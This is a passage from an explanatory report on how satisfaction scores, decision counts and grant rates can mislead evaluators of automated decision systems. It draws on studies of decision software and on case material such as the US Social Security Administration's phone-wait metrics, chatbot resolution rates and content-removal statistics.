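| All correct decisions | 800 | 700 |

Under both systems, satisfied applicants are more likely to have received a correct decision. Under the old system, 90% of satisfied applicants received one, compared with 70% of unsatisfied applicants. An analyst using those rates would expect 300 more satisfied applicants to bring 60 more correct decisions, for a total of 860. The actual total is 700, because the missing check results in 160 fewer correct decisions than expected. Accuracy has therefore fallen by ten percentage points even though satisfaction has risen by 30.

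In this case the treatment harms the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list two other causes. Something unmeasured may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may improve the surrogate for some people and the outcome for others. The second could happen if a system pleased applicants with simple claims, which would have been decided correctly anyway, but mishandled the complicated ones.

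The paradox is a stronger objection than the selection formula. Under the normality assumption, choosing among existing systems by a positively correlated proxy still helps on average, if only a little. But changing a system to raise the proxy may not help, even if the correlation was strong among past users.

### How far the objections go

Defenders can reply that a weak proxy is often good enough. A gain of 0.56 standard deviations in quality is almost free if the office already runs the survey. Perfect testing would add another 1.31, so it is worth paying for only if it costs less than 1.31 times the value of one standard deviation. For software that sorts internal mail, where a standard deviation might be worth £2,000, the limit is about £2,600, and it seems unlikely that 20 systems could be tested for that. For a benefits system where a standard deviation is worth £1 million, the limit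 is £1.3 million. The calculation has to include losses to applicants as well as to the office, or it will understate the cost of wrongful refusals.

An office can also check for the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use earlier trials that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome to estimate the probability that a new treatment will move them in opposite directions. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions for ruling out the paradox that researchers can test on observed data. An office could similarly record how each past software update changed satisfaction and audited accuracy. This takes some auditing, and a strong past correlation isn't enough by itself, because the risk can remain substantial when the true effects are small.

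The reply to the incentive objection is that the cost of gaming limits how much of it happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that if manipulation uses up resources, the employer should weigh that waste against the real work the incentive produces, which argues for a weaker incentive but not necessarily for none. Suppose a supplier earns £1,000 for each point on its score. The first point gained by gaming costs it almost nothing, but the cost of each further point rises steadily by £200 a point. The supplier will stop at five points, because another would cost more than it earns. If the cost rose by £400 a point, it would stop at two and a half. If the cost of real improvement also starts near zero and rises steadily, halving the payment halves both real and false gains, whereas making gaming more expensive reduces only the false ones.

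This reply is weaker for software than for people. A police officer had to strike a bargain with each burglar, but a supplier that wants to survey only satisfied customers can change the rule once, and the change applies to every later case without further effort. The supplier is limited mainly by the risk that somebody will notice.

Campbell, like many others, assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would reduce the corruption of indicators, though he noted that another researcher doubted it. He put more weight on studying how people uncover corruption and why some indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to it. In Texarkana, for example, an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were teaching.

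## Whether satisfied users have received good decisions

The example of a buyer choosing among 20 systems assumed a correlation of 0.3 between satisfaction and quality. Researchers have studied the actual relationship for decades, mostly in laboratories, where people use a computer to help solve problems with known answers and then report how satisfied they are.

### Early studies of decision software

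Decision support systems are programs that help managers with tasks such as forecasting. Evaluators often judged them by users' satisfaction, since few companies recorded how good the resulting decisions were. Parikh and Fazlollahi (2002), in *An Empirical Examination of the User Satisfaction/System Effectiveness Interrelation*, tested whether satisfaction was a safe substitute for measuring decision quality. They gave 141 business students four sets of past data, asked them to pick the most suitable forecasting model for each, and measured how far each choice was from the experts' choice. The software also offered 117 of the students guidance on choosing.

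Among those 117, overall satisfaction shared only 7.1% of its variance with decision quality. Detailed questions about six aspects of the software, including usefulness and ease of use, raised the figure to 15.9%. Satisfaction had no detectable relationship with how much the students learned or how long they took.

A shared variance of 7.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, close to the 0.3 in the example. If satisfaction and quality follow a joint normal distribution, a user who is more satisfied than average has about a 59% chance of having made a better decision than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

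Parikh and Fazlollahi designed the experiment to resemble ordinary business, where a manager may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was good. Satisfaction can hardly reflect a result the user doesn't know yet. Even users who know how they did may draw the wrong conclusion about the software. In a 1990 experiment by Hufnagel that they cite, successful users credited their own effort and understanding, while unsuccessful users blamed luck and the system.

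Yuthas et al. had people manage inventory with a computerized accounting system, and compared their performance with their satisfaction and their use of the system. Satisfaction and use were both closely related to performance, but not closely enough to replace it as a measure. Task complexity and the feedback people received also affected the three measures differently, so a correlation found on one task may not hold on another.

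These studies compared individual users, but a buyer needs to compare systems. If individual scores are noisy but unbiased, averaging thousands of them could still rank two systems correctly. A more direct test is to give people two versions of a system and see whether the version with the higher satisfaction score also produces better decisions.

### Comparing versions of a system

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran such a test with photographs of meals. People judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer for half the meals by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing four photographs of similar meals.

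Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind. When it was wrong, they were worse at catching the mistake with the kind most of them preferred, answering correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the photographs.

Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was usually right. Weighted by how often it was right, those results give an accuracy of about 73% for the lists and 74% for the photographs. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, accuracy would have been 64.5% and 70.5%. An office that chose the more popular version might not notice any harm until the system began making more mistakes.

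The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the photographs. People's preferences at a supplier's demonstration, where they pay attention to the software, may differ from their preferences when they are trying to get through their own work.

In the meal experiment, people who received explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who received only recommendations, and they were also more accurate, at 74% against 68%. But the kind of explanation that people trusted more was worse for catching errors.

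Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested explanations that contained no useful information. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which hypothetical people should claim Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the largest total payout. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, and then took a test of ten more without help. One group of 63 saw only these answers during practice. A second group also received "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add nothing, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most in the long run. The third group instead received reasons they could apply to other cases, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

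On the test, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given placebic explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Yet the groups that received useful and placebic explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, although this result only just passed the statistical test for equivalence. The advantage of useful explanations over none was also uncertain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned for accuracy but not for the size of their errors.

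The same survey contains some of the better evidence for satisfaction scores. People who agreed that the practice had prepared them well for the test made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), but satisfaction with the agent was barely correlated with error (−0.07). The test showed people their errors as they went, so they knew how well they had done when they filled in the survey. They could report their own success reasonably well, but apparently could not tell how much the explanations had contributed to it.

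### Feeling faster

Much of the evidence on whether AI tools help software developers comes from asking the developers, who can watch their own work progress. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), developers who accept more of a tool's suggestions generally report feeling more productive and satisfied, but these reports may not match what they finally ship.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with the time their work actually took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut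 their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

Other people have underestimated how much a tool helped them. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers had to build a small web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer works. Those with Copilot were about 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). An evaluator therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism. In both trials, developers had to guess how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

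The slowdown may no longer apply. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut estimated completion times by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers who expected the most from AI were reluctant to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

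Self-reports also depend heavily on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When the questions were about how much AI had multiplied the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. To show how speed can rise more than value, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but adds little to the project. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could examine the public output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

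### Favourable outcomes

Experiments support the assumption in the benefits office example that satisfaction depends heavily on the outcome. In *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations* (Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026), 101 people worked through 40 everyday problems with four simulated advice systems. In one problem, the user had to choose between breathable and waterproof shoes for sightseeing in Rome on a hot day with a chance of storms. The user chose, the system gave its own choice, and the program announced the final decision and what happened next.

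People's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 42.5 points higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. It was 20.5 points higher when the system had agreed with them, but only 1.9 points higher when the system had a better overall record. The researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, so a good result was not evidence that the advice had been sensible, and people gave lower scores to decisions that were merely unlucky.

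Some details of the design make these effects look larger or smaller than they might be elsewhere. The survey asked specifically about satisfaction with the outcome, so the outcome could be expected to matter most. The systems' records differed only slightly, with six good results in ten against four. In every disagreement that Musicò and colleagues analysed, the system overruled the user, and people may have resented being overruled more than the disagreement itself.

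Asking users whether a system is fair has the same problem as asking whether they are satisfied. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than the effect of telling them the algorithm was very biased against particular groups.

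Surveying refused applicants separately removes much of the outcome's effect on satisfaction. Suppose again that 10% of eligible applicants who are refused are satisfied, as are 30% of ineligible ones. System A refuses 300 people, of whom 20 are eligible, so about 29% of the 300 are satisfied. System B also refuses 300 people, but 210 of them are eligible, so only 16% are satisfied. The gap is 13 points, compared with less than four when the office surveys everyone together. But if applicants can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one, 30% will be satisfied under both systems, and the comparison won't show which system wrongly refuses more people.

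### Who replies

Even if users judge well, the office hears only from those who answer the survey. System A satisfies 720 of its 1,000 applicants, or 72%. Suppose 10% of satisfied applicants reply and 30% of dissatisfied ones do, because angry people have more reason to write. The office then receives 72 satisfied replies and 84 dissatisfied ones, and reports a satisfaction score of 46%. If the response rates are reversed, it receives 216 satisfied replies and 28 dissatisfied ones, and reports 89%.

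In general, if s is the true share of satisfied users, and a and b are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, the reported score is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

If a and b are equal, the formula gives s, however low the response rate. A low response rate therefore doesn't bias the result if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, but the survey alone can't show whether they are.

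Sending more surveys doesn't help. With 156 replies, the usual margin of error around 46% is about eight points, so the range already excludes the true figure of 72%. Surveying 100,000 applicants with the same response rates would shrink the margin to less than one point, but the estimate would still be 46%. Without any assumption about the 844 people who didn't reply, the office knows only that the share of satisfied applicants is between 7% (if none of the 844 are satisfied) and 92% (if all of them are).

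A small follow-up can narrow this range considerably, and is more useful here than 99,000 extra surveys. Suppose the office picks 50 of the 844 at random and keeps phoning until all of them answer, and 38 say they are satisfied. Weighting that 76% to represent all 844 and combining it with the original replies gives an estimate of about 71%, close to the true figure.

Low response rates are common. When METR emailed people for its survey of technical workers, only about 2% replied, and METR warns that its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias. People who reported larger gains also tended to use AI more, so the results depend partly on whether heavy users were more likely to reply.

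Some users never get the chance to reply. The Social Security Administration's phone survey, for example, omits callers served only by automation. Chatbots' thumbs-up buttons, like voluntary surveys, record only the opinions of users who choose to respond, and developers who train a model on the clicks can pass the resulting bias on to it.

### What a grade means

Offices usually average satisfaction scores. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although users have indicated only that 2 is better than 1 and 5 is better than 4.

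Liu and Han (2023), in *5−4 ≠ 4−3*, tested the assumption that the steps between grades are equal, using 15,337 web searches that users had graded from 1 to 5 in four earlier studies. They measured how much the quality of the results and the effort of searching differed between neighbouring grades. In one laboratory study, the share of the first ten results that users found useful differed by 3 percentage points between grades 5 and 4, by 4 points between 4 and 3, by 4 points between 3 and 2, and by 24 points between 2 and 1.

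Uneven steps between grades can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose everyone gives one search engine a 3, while 60% of users give another a 5 and the rest give it a 1. The second engine looks better, with an average of 3.4 against 3.0. But if the steps match those in the laboratory study, a search graded 3 has 28 points more useful results than one graded 1, and a search graded 5 has 35 points more. The first engine is then 28 points above the level of grade 1, and the second is 21 points above it (60% of 35). Reporting the share of users who gave each grade would at least show that 40% gave the second engine the lowest grade.

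No single correction works for all uneven steps between grades. Liu and Han found that the step from 5 to 4 usually reflected a smaller change in the search than the step from 4 to 3, but the size and even the direction of the difference varied with the setting and the kind of search. In one study of everyday searches, the share of relevant results changed more between 3 and 2 than between 2 and 1, the reverse of the laboratory pattern. Liu and Han object only to treating grades as evenly spaced without checking, not to collecting them.

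People can also mean different things by the same grade. Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2018), in *Easy to Please*, asked 526 people to browse a film catalogue and choose several films to watch. To measure how easily each person was pleased, they also asked how satisfied that person would be with ten films picked at random. After adjusting for this, they found that satisfaction with the chosen films was independent of how people felt about the interface. Without such an adjustment, a poor benefits system could score higher in a town of easily pleased applicants than a good system does in a town of demanding ones. Assigning applicants to systems at random would also solve the problem.

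The meaning of a rating can also change over time. Rating inflation occurs when ratings rise without a matching rise in quality. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found it on an online marketplace for freelance work and attributed it largely to raters not wanting to harm the person they were rating. As top ratings become normal, four stars starts to look like a complaint, so raters become even more reluctant to give it.

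Suppose customers rate good service 5 and acceptable service 4. If 60% of service is good and the rest is acceptable, the average score is 4.6. If customers later rate both 5, the average rises to the maximum of 5.0, even if the share of good service has fallen to 40%. The score then can't rise any further if service improves.

People may feel less need to be kind when rating software than when rating a worker whose job is at risk. If so, a chatbot that matches human agents on satisfaction, as Klarna's reportedly does, might be doing better than the agents. Comparing the scores requires knowing whether customers thought they were rating the agent, the software or the company.

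### How operators raise the score

*Gaming the Score* (Grayson, 2026) describes seven ways staff distort customer surveys, but gives no figures for how common each one is. Grayson works for Ipsos, a research company that sells such surveys and advice on protecting them. Most of his examples involve employees, but software can do many of the same things automatically.

Selective surveying means choosing which customers to ask. An account manager might survey only long-standing, satisfied clients, and a chatbot supplier might survey customers only after conversations that its own software has marked as resolved. Operators can also manipulate the timing by asking immediately after a successful transaction, before anything can go wrong. The operator of a benefits system, for example, might ask when the approval message arrives instead of when the first payment does.

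Grayson describes "rigged processes" in which an employee who knows that a survey starts at the end of each call gets an upset customer to hang up before it begins. A chatbot could similarly transfer angry customers to a person before its survey appears, so that their complaints count against the person.

Other methods change the answers people give. Staff may ask for a high score, saying "I'll get in trouble if it's not a perfect score", or offer a discount in return for one. They may also fill in the survey themselves, or keep tapping the smiling face on a feedback machine. The survey's design can also favour high scores, by leaving out questions likely to attract criticism or by colouring the low numbers red and the high ones green.

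To prevent this, Grayson recommends that an independent system survey a random sample of customers at fixed points. This would stop an operator from choosing whom to ask and when, but not from pleading for five stars beforehand. He also suggests looking for unusual patterns, not tying bonuses or job security solely to the scores, and comparing the scores with complaints and reviews. A supplier that inflates its score by surveying only satisfied customers will have more trouble hiding a rise in complaints.

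Automation makes some of these practices easier to detect. A rule that sends surveys only to successful applicants has to be written into the software, whereas an employee's spoken request for a good rating leaves no record. A buyer whose contract gives it access to the survey rules can read them and compare the list of people surveyed with the full list of cases.

### When users can judge

Users can judge a decision better if they see its result soon. People using a search engine can open a page and find out within seconds whether it helps, whereas Parikh and Fazlollahi's students had much less evidence to judge by. In the laboratory study that Liu and Han used, the share of results that users found useful was 35 percentage points higher in searches they graded 5 for satisfaction than in those they graded 1. The same users judged both usefulness and satisfaction, so the comparison has no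 independent check, but it suggests that their satisfaction grades reflected more than mood.

To judge a decision, users also have to know what the right one would have been. A customer whose bank blocks a card payment knows whether she was trying to make it, but a patient whose insurer refuses a scan may not know whether it was medically necessary. To judge a tool meant to save time, users need to know how long the work would have taken without it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial finished their tasks and experienced any delay themselves, but they didn't know that figure, and their estimates of the tool's effect were wrong by almost 40 percentage points.

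Finally, satisfaction scores reflect the quality of decisions only if users bear the cost of mistakes. System C satisfies 90% of applicants partly because the 300 people it wrongly pays have no immediate reason to complain. Taxpayers bear the cost of those payments, or the recipients do if the office later demands the money back. A customer service bot that gives refunds to everyone who asks would get excellent ratings for similar reasons.

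Users are well placed to judge some automated tasks. A passenger who asks an airline's chatbot to move her flight to Tuesday sees the new booking within a minute, knows which day she wanted, and misses her trip if the booking is wrong. Her rating is good evidence of whether the chatbot made the change correctly, but weaker evidence of whether the fare was right, since she may not know the airline's pricing rules.

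An operator can sometimes bring a decision closer to these conditions by changing the survey. A benefits office could wait until after the first payment and ask whether the money arrived, whether it matched the amount in the letter, and whether the applicant had to contact the office again. Applicants can answer these questions from experience, but they usually can't tell whether the amount in the letter was correct.

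## What decision counts show about work done

A decision count comes from a log, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the service, but someone has to decide what the log records. Suppose a woman phones a benefits office about a missing payment. Her first call gets a busy signal, her second gets an automated answer that doesn't help, and her third reaches an employee who solves the problem. The office could record one case, two calls served or three calls received. If it counts the automated answer as a call served, it can claim that automation handles half its work.

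A count therefore depends on how an organisation defines a case, when it considers the case closed, whom it credits with closing it, and how it records people who give up. Figures for the national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, show how much these choices matter. The agency published the figures, a senator disputed them, and auditors recalculated them.

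Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the audit in July 2025, after her staff phoned the Social Security Administration (SSA) and waited far longer than the published average. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, covered the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. The auditors concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved because of a new phone system and reassigned staff. The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. The auditors made no recommendations, as Fox News pointed out.

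"Accurate" here means the agency's figures matched its data and its own definitions. Of about 94 million calls, automation handled 35 million and employees handled 33 million. Callers or the agency abandoned another 23 million, and 3 million got a busy signal.

### What counts as one call

The auditors say automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the previous fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in this one. Part of that increase came from the way the agency counted.

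Until April 2025, the Social Security Administration counted each response from its automated menu as a call. A person who asked how to replace a Social Security card and where to find a local office added two calls to the total. The agency then changed its method, but the year's 35 million automated calls still include the responses from the earlier months, according to a footnote in its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*.

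The agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, sent Warren a letter with a table of totals that put automation's share of all calls at 42% from October to April and 30% from May to August (Bisignano, 2025). By a rough estimate, automation would have handled about 28 million calls instead of 35 million if its share had been 30% all year. Callers' needs may have changed too, since calls surged early in 2025 after Congress changed the benefits of more than 3 million people.

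The starting figure of 300,000 is also doubtful. Bisignano's table lists 11.2 million self-service calls in the first 11 months of the previous fiscal year, or about a million a month. By his figures, automated calls roughly tripled instead of growing almost tenfold. The auditors' own figures are inconsistent too. Going from 300,000 to 2.9 million calls a month would add about 31 million a year, but a 65% rise to 68 million adds only about 27 million, even though employees answered more calls as well. The agency probably used two definitions of an automated call. Its annual report gives 31.8 million callers served in the earlier year, whereas the 65% rise implies about 41 million. The auditors say they didn't check the earlier year's data, which came from a different phone system.

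In these documents, "callers" and "customers served" both mean calls, so a system's count can rise when it fails to solve people's problems and they phone again.

### Closing a case, and who gets the credit

The agency records a call as abandoned in the automated menu if the caller hangs up before giving a response or completing a task. It recorded 3.8 million such calls between May and September 2025. The agency apparently counts a caller as served if they pick an option, hear something irrelevant and hang up.

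The agency asks callers whether it solved their problem, and 87% of respondents said it did so on the first contact. But the survey omits callers served only by automation, who account for about half of the calls served. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments on its website, but the website combines feedback on all types of service, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General.

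It can be just as hard to tell whether automation or employees did the work. In its annual report, the Social Security Administration says it enabled nearly 90% of calls to be handled "via self-service or convenient callbacks". In a callback, an employee talks to the caller and does as much work as if the caller had stayed on the line. Automation alone accounted for 51% of calls served and 37% of calls received.

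Some of the improvement also came from reassigning staff. In July 2025 the agency began having about 1,000 field office employees a day answer the national line instead of doing their usual work. The line's average speed of answer, the agency's main measure of waiting, fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Agency managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems in field offices, but the auditors didn't check. If those offices fell behind on appointments, the phone line's count would rise while the agency as a whole did no more work.

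A field office can also appear faster by ending a visit earlier in the process. In Government Executive's *In partisan letter, Bisignano shifts blame on 1-800 call times*, Jessica LaPointe, president of the union council for field office staff, said that someone who needed a replacement card used to wait 30 minutes in the lobby and receive the card by post about two weeks later. Now, she said, the person waits 21 minutes to reach the window and gets an appointment an average of 35 days away. LaPointe was arguing against staff cuts, and her example isn't an audited average, but in a case like this an office that timed only the wait for the window would record a nine-minute improvement even though the card came weeks later than before.

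### People who give up

About 25 million calls in the year ended without service. The agency describes most of them as "abandoned in queue", which covers three events: the caller hung up while on hold, the caller didn't answer after the system tried three times to call back, or the agency promised a callback and didn't make it by the end of the day. In the last case, the agency cancels the request rather than carrying it over, so a caller who was still waiting is counted as having abandoned the call.

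None of these people are counted in the published average waiting time, which includes only waits that end in a conversation. It leaves out callers who abandoned the queue in March 2025, after waiting 38 minutes on average. The published average can therefore fall because more people are turned away. In March, 29.4% of calls for an employee met a busy signal, by far the highest rate of the year. Yet the average speed of answer improved from 26.1 minutes in February to 19.7 in March, and the number of callers served reached its highest monthly total, 7.7 million. Turning callers away keeps the queue shorter, though other things may also have shortened it.

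A better indicator is the share of callers asking for an employee who actually reach one. According to Bisignano, this answer rate was 55% from October 2024 to August 2025, down slightly from 58% a year earlier, although the number of callers served had risen sharply. The August figures support his claim of improvement, as the rate rose from 62% in August 2024 to 75% in August 2025.

### How long callers waited

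The average speed of answer measures how long callers hold before an employee answers. When the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers a callback, and the agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and 23.8 million through callbacks. Nextgov, in *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, gives average waits of 59 minutes on hold and 111 minutes for a callback. With callbacks counted as zero, the average is

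(9.3 × 59) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 17 minutes.

With the callback waits included, it is

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 96 minutes.

The auditors' figures are slightly lower, at 15 minutes for the average speed of answer and 108.6 minutes for callbacks. Nextgov seems to have averaged the 12 monthly figures without giving busier months more weight. An average speed of answer of 15 minutes implies that people on hold waited about 53 minutes, which brings the overall average to 93 minutes. With either set of figures, people who reached an employee waited about an hour and a half on average, and the published figure was about a sixth of that.

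The agency says it leaves out callbacks because these callers aren't actively waiting on hold. The distinction is reasonable, since someone expecting a callback can cook dinner or go to work. Bisignano also told lawmakers that the agency had changed the figures it published to avoid discouraging people from calling, and he has defended the calculation as a "long-standing methodology". Officials who spoke to Government Executive claimed that he had begun excluding callback time, but his table suggests that the agency was already doing so the year before. The change was in the number of callbacks. The last row of this comparison is calculated from the others.

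| October to August | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 29 min | 16 min |
| Average wait on hold | 41 min | 57 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 71 min | 113 min |
| Callbacks as a share of calls employees answered | 31% | 73% |
| Average wait, counting both | 50 min | 98 min |

The published average speed of answer nearly halved, while waits on hold and for a callback both rose by more than a third. If callbacks had stayed at 31%, the average would have risen to about 39 minutes.

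Whether service got worse over those months depends on how unpleasant it is to wait for a callback. Let w be how bad a minute of waiting for a callback is compared with a minute on hold. The agency's measure sets w at zero. The average caller's burden, in equivalent minutes on hold, was 28 + 22w in the first period and 15.5 + 82w in the second. These are equal when w is about 0.21, which means that about five minutes of waiting for a callback is as bad as one minute on hold. If w is higher than that, service got worse.

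Waits did improve by the end of the year, though. In September 2025 callers waited an average of 19 minutes on hold or 62 minutes for a callback. Since the average speed of answer was seven minutes, about 37% of callers must have held (7 divided by 19), so the average wait across both groups was about 46 minutes. Even with callback time counted in full, that is slightly less than the 50 minutes for 2023–24. The same calculation for January 2025, the worst month, gives about two and a quarter hours.

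These results match a figure that the auditors reportedly removed. According to The New Republic, which cites The Washington Post, an earlier draft of the audit gave a "total wait time" averaging 46 minutes to more than two hours. Common Dreams quotes the Post as reporting that the figure was deleted after the agency reviewed the draft. The published audit still gives hold and callback times separately, so readers could work out the total, though few would. The Social Security Administration told the public in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to seven.

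The agency's other figures seem contradictory because they treat callbacks differently. The average wait can be below 20 minutes even when few calls are answered that quickly, if the average counts a callback as zero and the percentage answered within 20 minutes counts the whole wait. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) argued that the average couldn't be that low because the agency's own website showed fewer than 10% of calls answered within 20 minutes. The annual report has the same mismatch, with an average of 15 minutes and only 13.9% of calls answered within ten. If callbacks counted as zero in both figures, at least 72% of calls would have met the ten-minute limit.

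The agency now aims for an average speed of answer of six minutes in fiscal 2026 and three minutes in fiscal 2027. If people on hold still waited 19 minutes, it could meet the three-minute target by raising the share of callbacks from 63% to 84%, without anyone speaking to an employee sooner.

### When a customer leaves the chat

Suppliers of customer service chatbots must also decide how to count customers who go silent. They often report a resolution rate, the share of conversations they count as resolved, or a deflection rate, the share that never reach a human employee. Intercom, which sells customer service software, launched a chatbot called Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. Intercom's definition of a resolution includes "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer leaves after the bot's last answer without asking for more help.

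Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 300 customers confirm that the bot solved their problem, 300 ask for a person, and 400 leave without comment. Intercom's definition counts the first and last groups as resolved, which gives a resolution rate of 70%. The true rate could be between 30% and 70%, depending on how many of the 400 got what they needed. At 99 cents per resolution, the supplier earns $693, including $396 from the customers who left without comment. It could earn more by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

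A client can improve the estimate by checking whether customers come back. If 100 of the 400 contact the company again about the same problem within a week, the upper limit falls to 60%. The check has to cover chat, phone, email and any other channel, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot will often phone. It still misses customers who have the same problem but don't contact the company again.

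Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work a voice bot had saved its staff. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing the bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, conceding that it hadn't adequately weighed all the relevant business considerations and that the jobs weren't redundant.

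Staff might have received even more calls without the bot, so the reversal doesn't show that it was useless. But a bot answers more calls than it saves employees from answering, because some of those customers will call again and others would have found the answer on the website. The bank needed to know how many calls staff would have received without the bot, which a log of the bot's conversations can't show.

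### Removing posts

Social media companies use software to find and remove posts that break their rules, and they publish the number removed. A rise in that number could mean that the software has improved, that users are posting more prohibited material, or that the company has tightened its rules.

Companies also publish a proactive rate, which is the percentage of posts they acted on that they found before any user reported them. Suppose users publish 10,000 posts that break the rules. The company's software finds 950, users report another 50, and the company removes all 1,000. Its proactive rate is 95%, although 90% of the prohibited posts are still online. If users stopped reporting posts, the rate would rise to 100%, but the company would remove only 950 posts.

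Prevalence instead measures what the software missed. Facebook estimates it by sampling views of content and having reviewers check the content. If ten of every 10,000 views are of hate speech, prevalence is 0.10%. A view is a more useful unit than a post, because a post that a million people see before its removal does more harm than one that nobody sees, but each counts as one removal.

Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Reports* show that the number of decisions can stay the same while the estimated prevalence of harmful content falls. The company acted on about 22 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and about the same number in the third quarter of 2021. Over that year, its estimate of the prevalence of hate speech fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 to three.

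Facebook wrote the definition of hate speech behind that estimate and trained the reviewers, so the improvement depends partly on their judgement. A global average can also hide a serious problem in one country or language. Prevalence includes only prohibited posts that stayed up, not permitted posts that were wrongly removed, so software that deleted every post would reduce it to zero.

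## What a grant rate shows when the right answer is unknown

A grant rate combines three quantities that an office usually can't observe separately. Let p be the share of requests that are eligible, s the share of eligible requests that the system grants, and f the share of ineligible requests that it grants. Then

grant rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

The office can read the grant rate from its log, but it needs ground truth to work out p, s or f. Suppose a health insurer receives 1,000 requests for treatment and grants 600 of them. Each row of this table is consistent with that result.

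| Share eligible | Eligible requests granted | Ineligible requests granted | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 75% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 240 | 240 |

The insurer denies 400 requests in every row. All 400 denials are correct in the first two rows, but half are wrong in the third and 60% in the fourth.

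An independent estimate of p can narrow the range. If auditors found that 80% of the requests were eligible, the insurer must have wrongly denied at least 200 people, because 800 qualified and it granted only 600 requests. If they found that 60% were eligible, they would learn much less, because that figure fits both the perfect insurer in the first row and the random one in the last.

In the formula, a change in the case mix, p, changes the grant rate by s − f times as much. An accurate system has a large s and a small f, so its grant rate depends heavily on who applies. A system that decided at random would have the same grant rate whoever applied.

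### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. In their main example, a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether he commits another crime while awaiting trial.

Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. If 10% of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender turned away 360 people who would have repaid. If 60% would have defaulted, it turned away 160. Its records are identical in the two cases, with a grant rate of 60% and a default rate of 5%.

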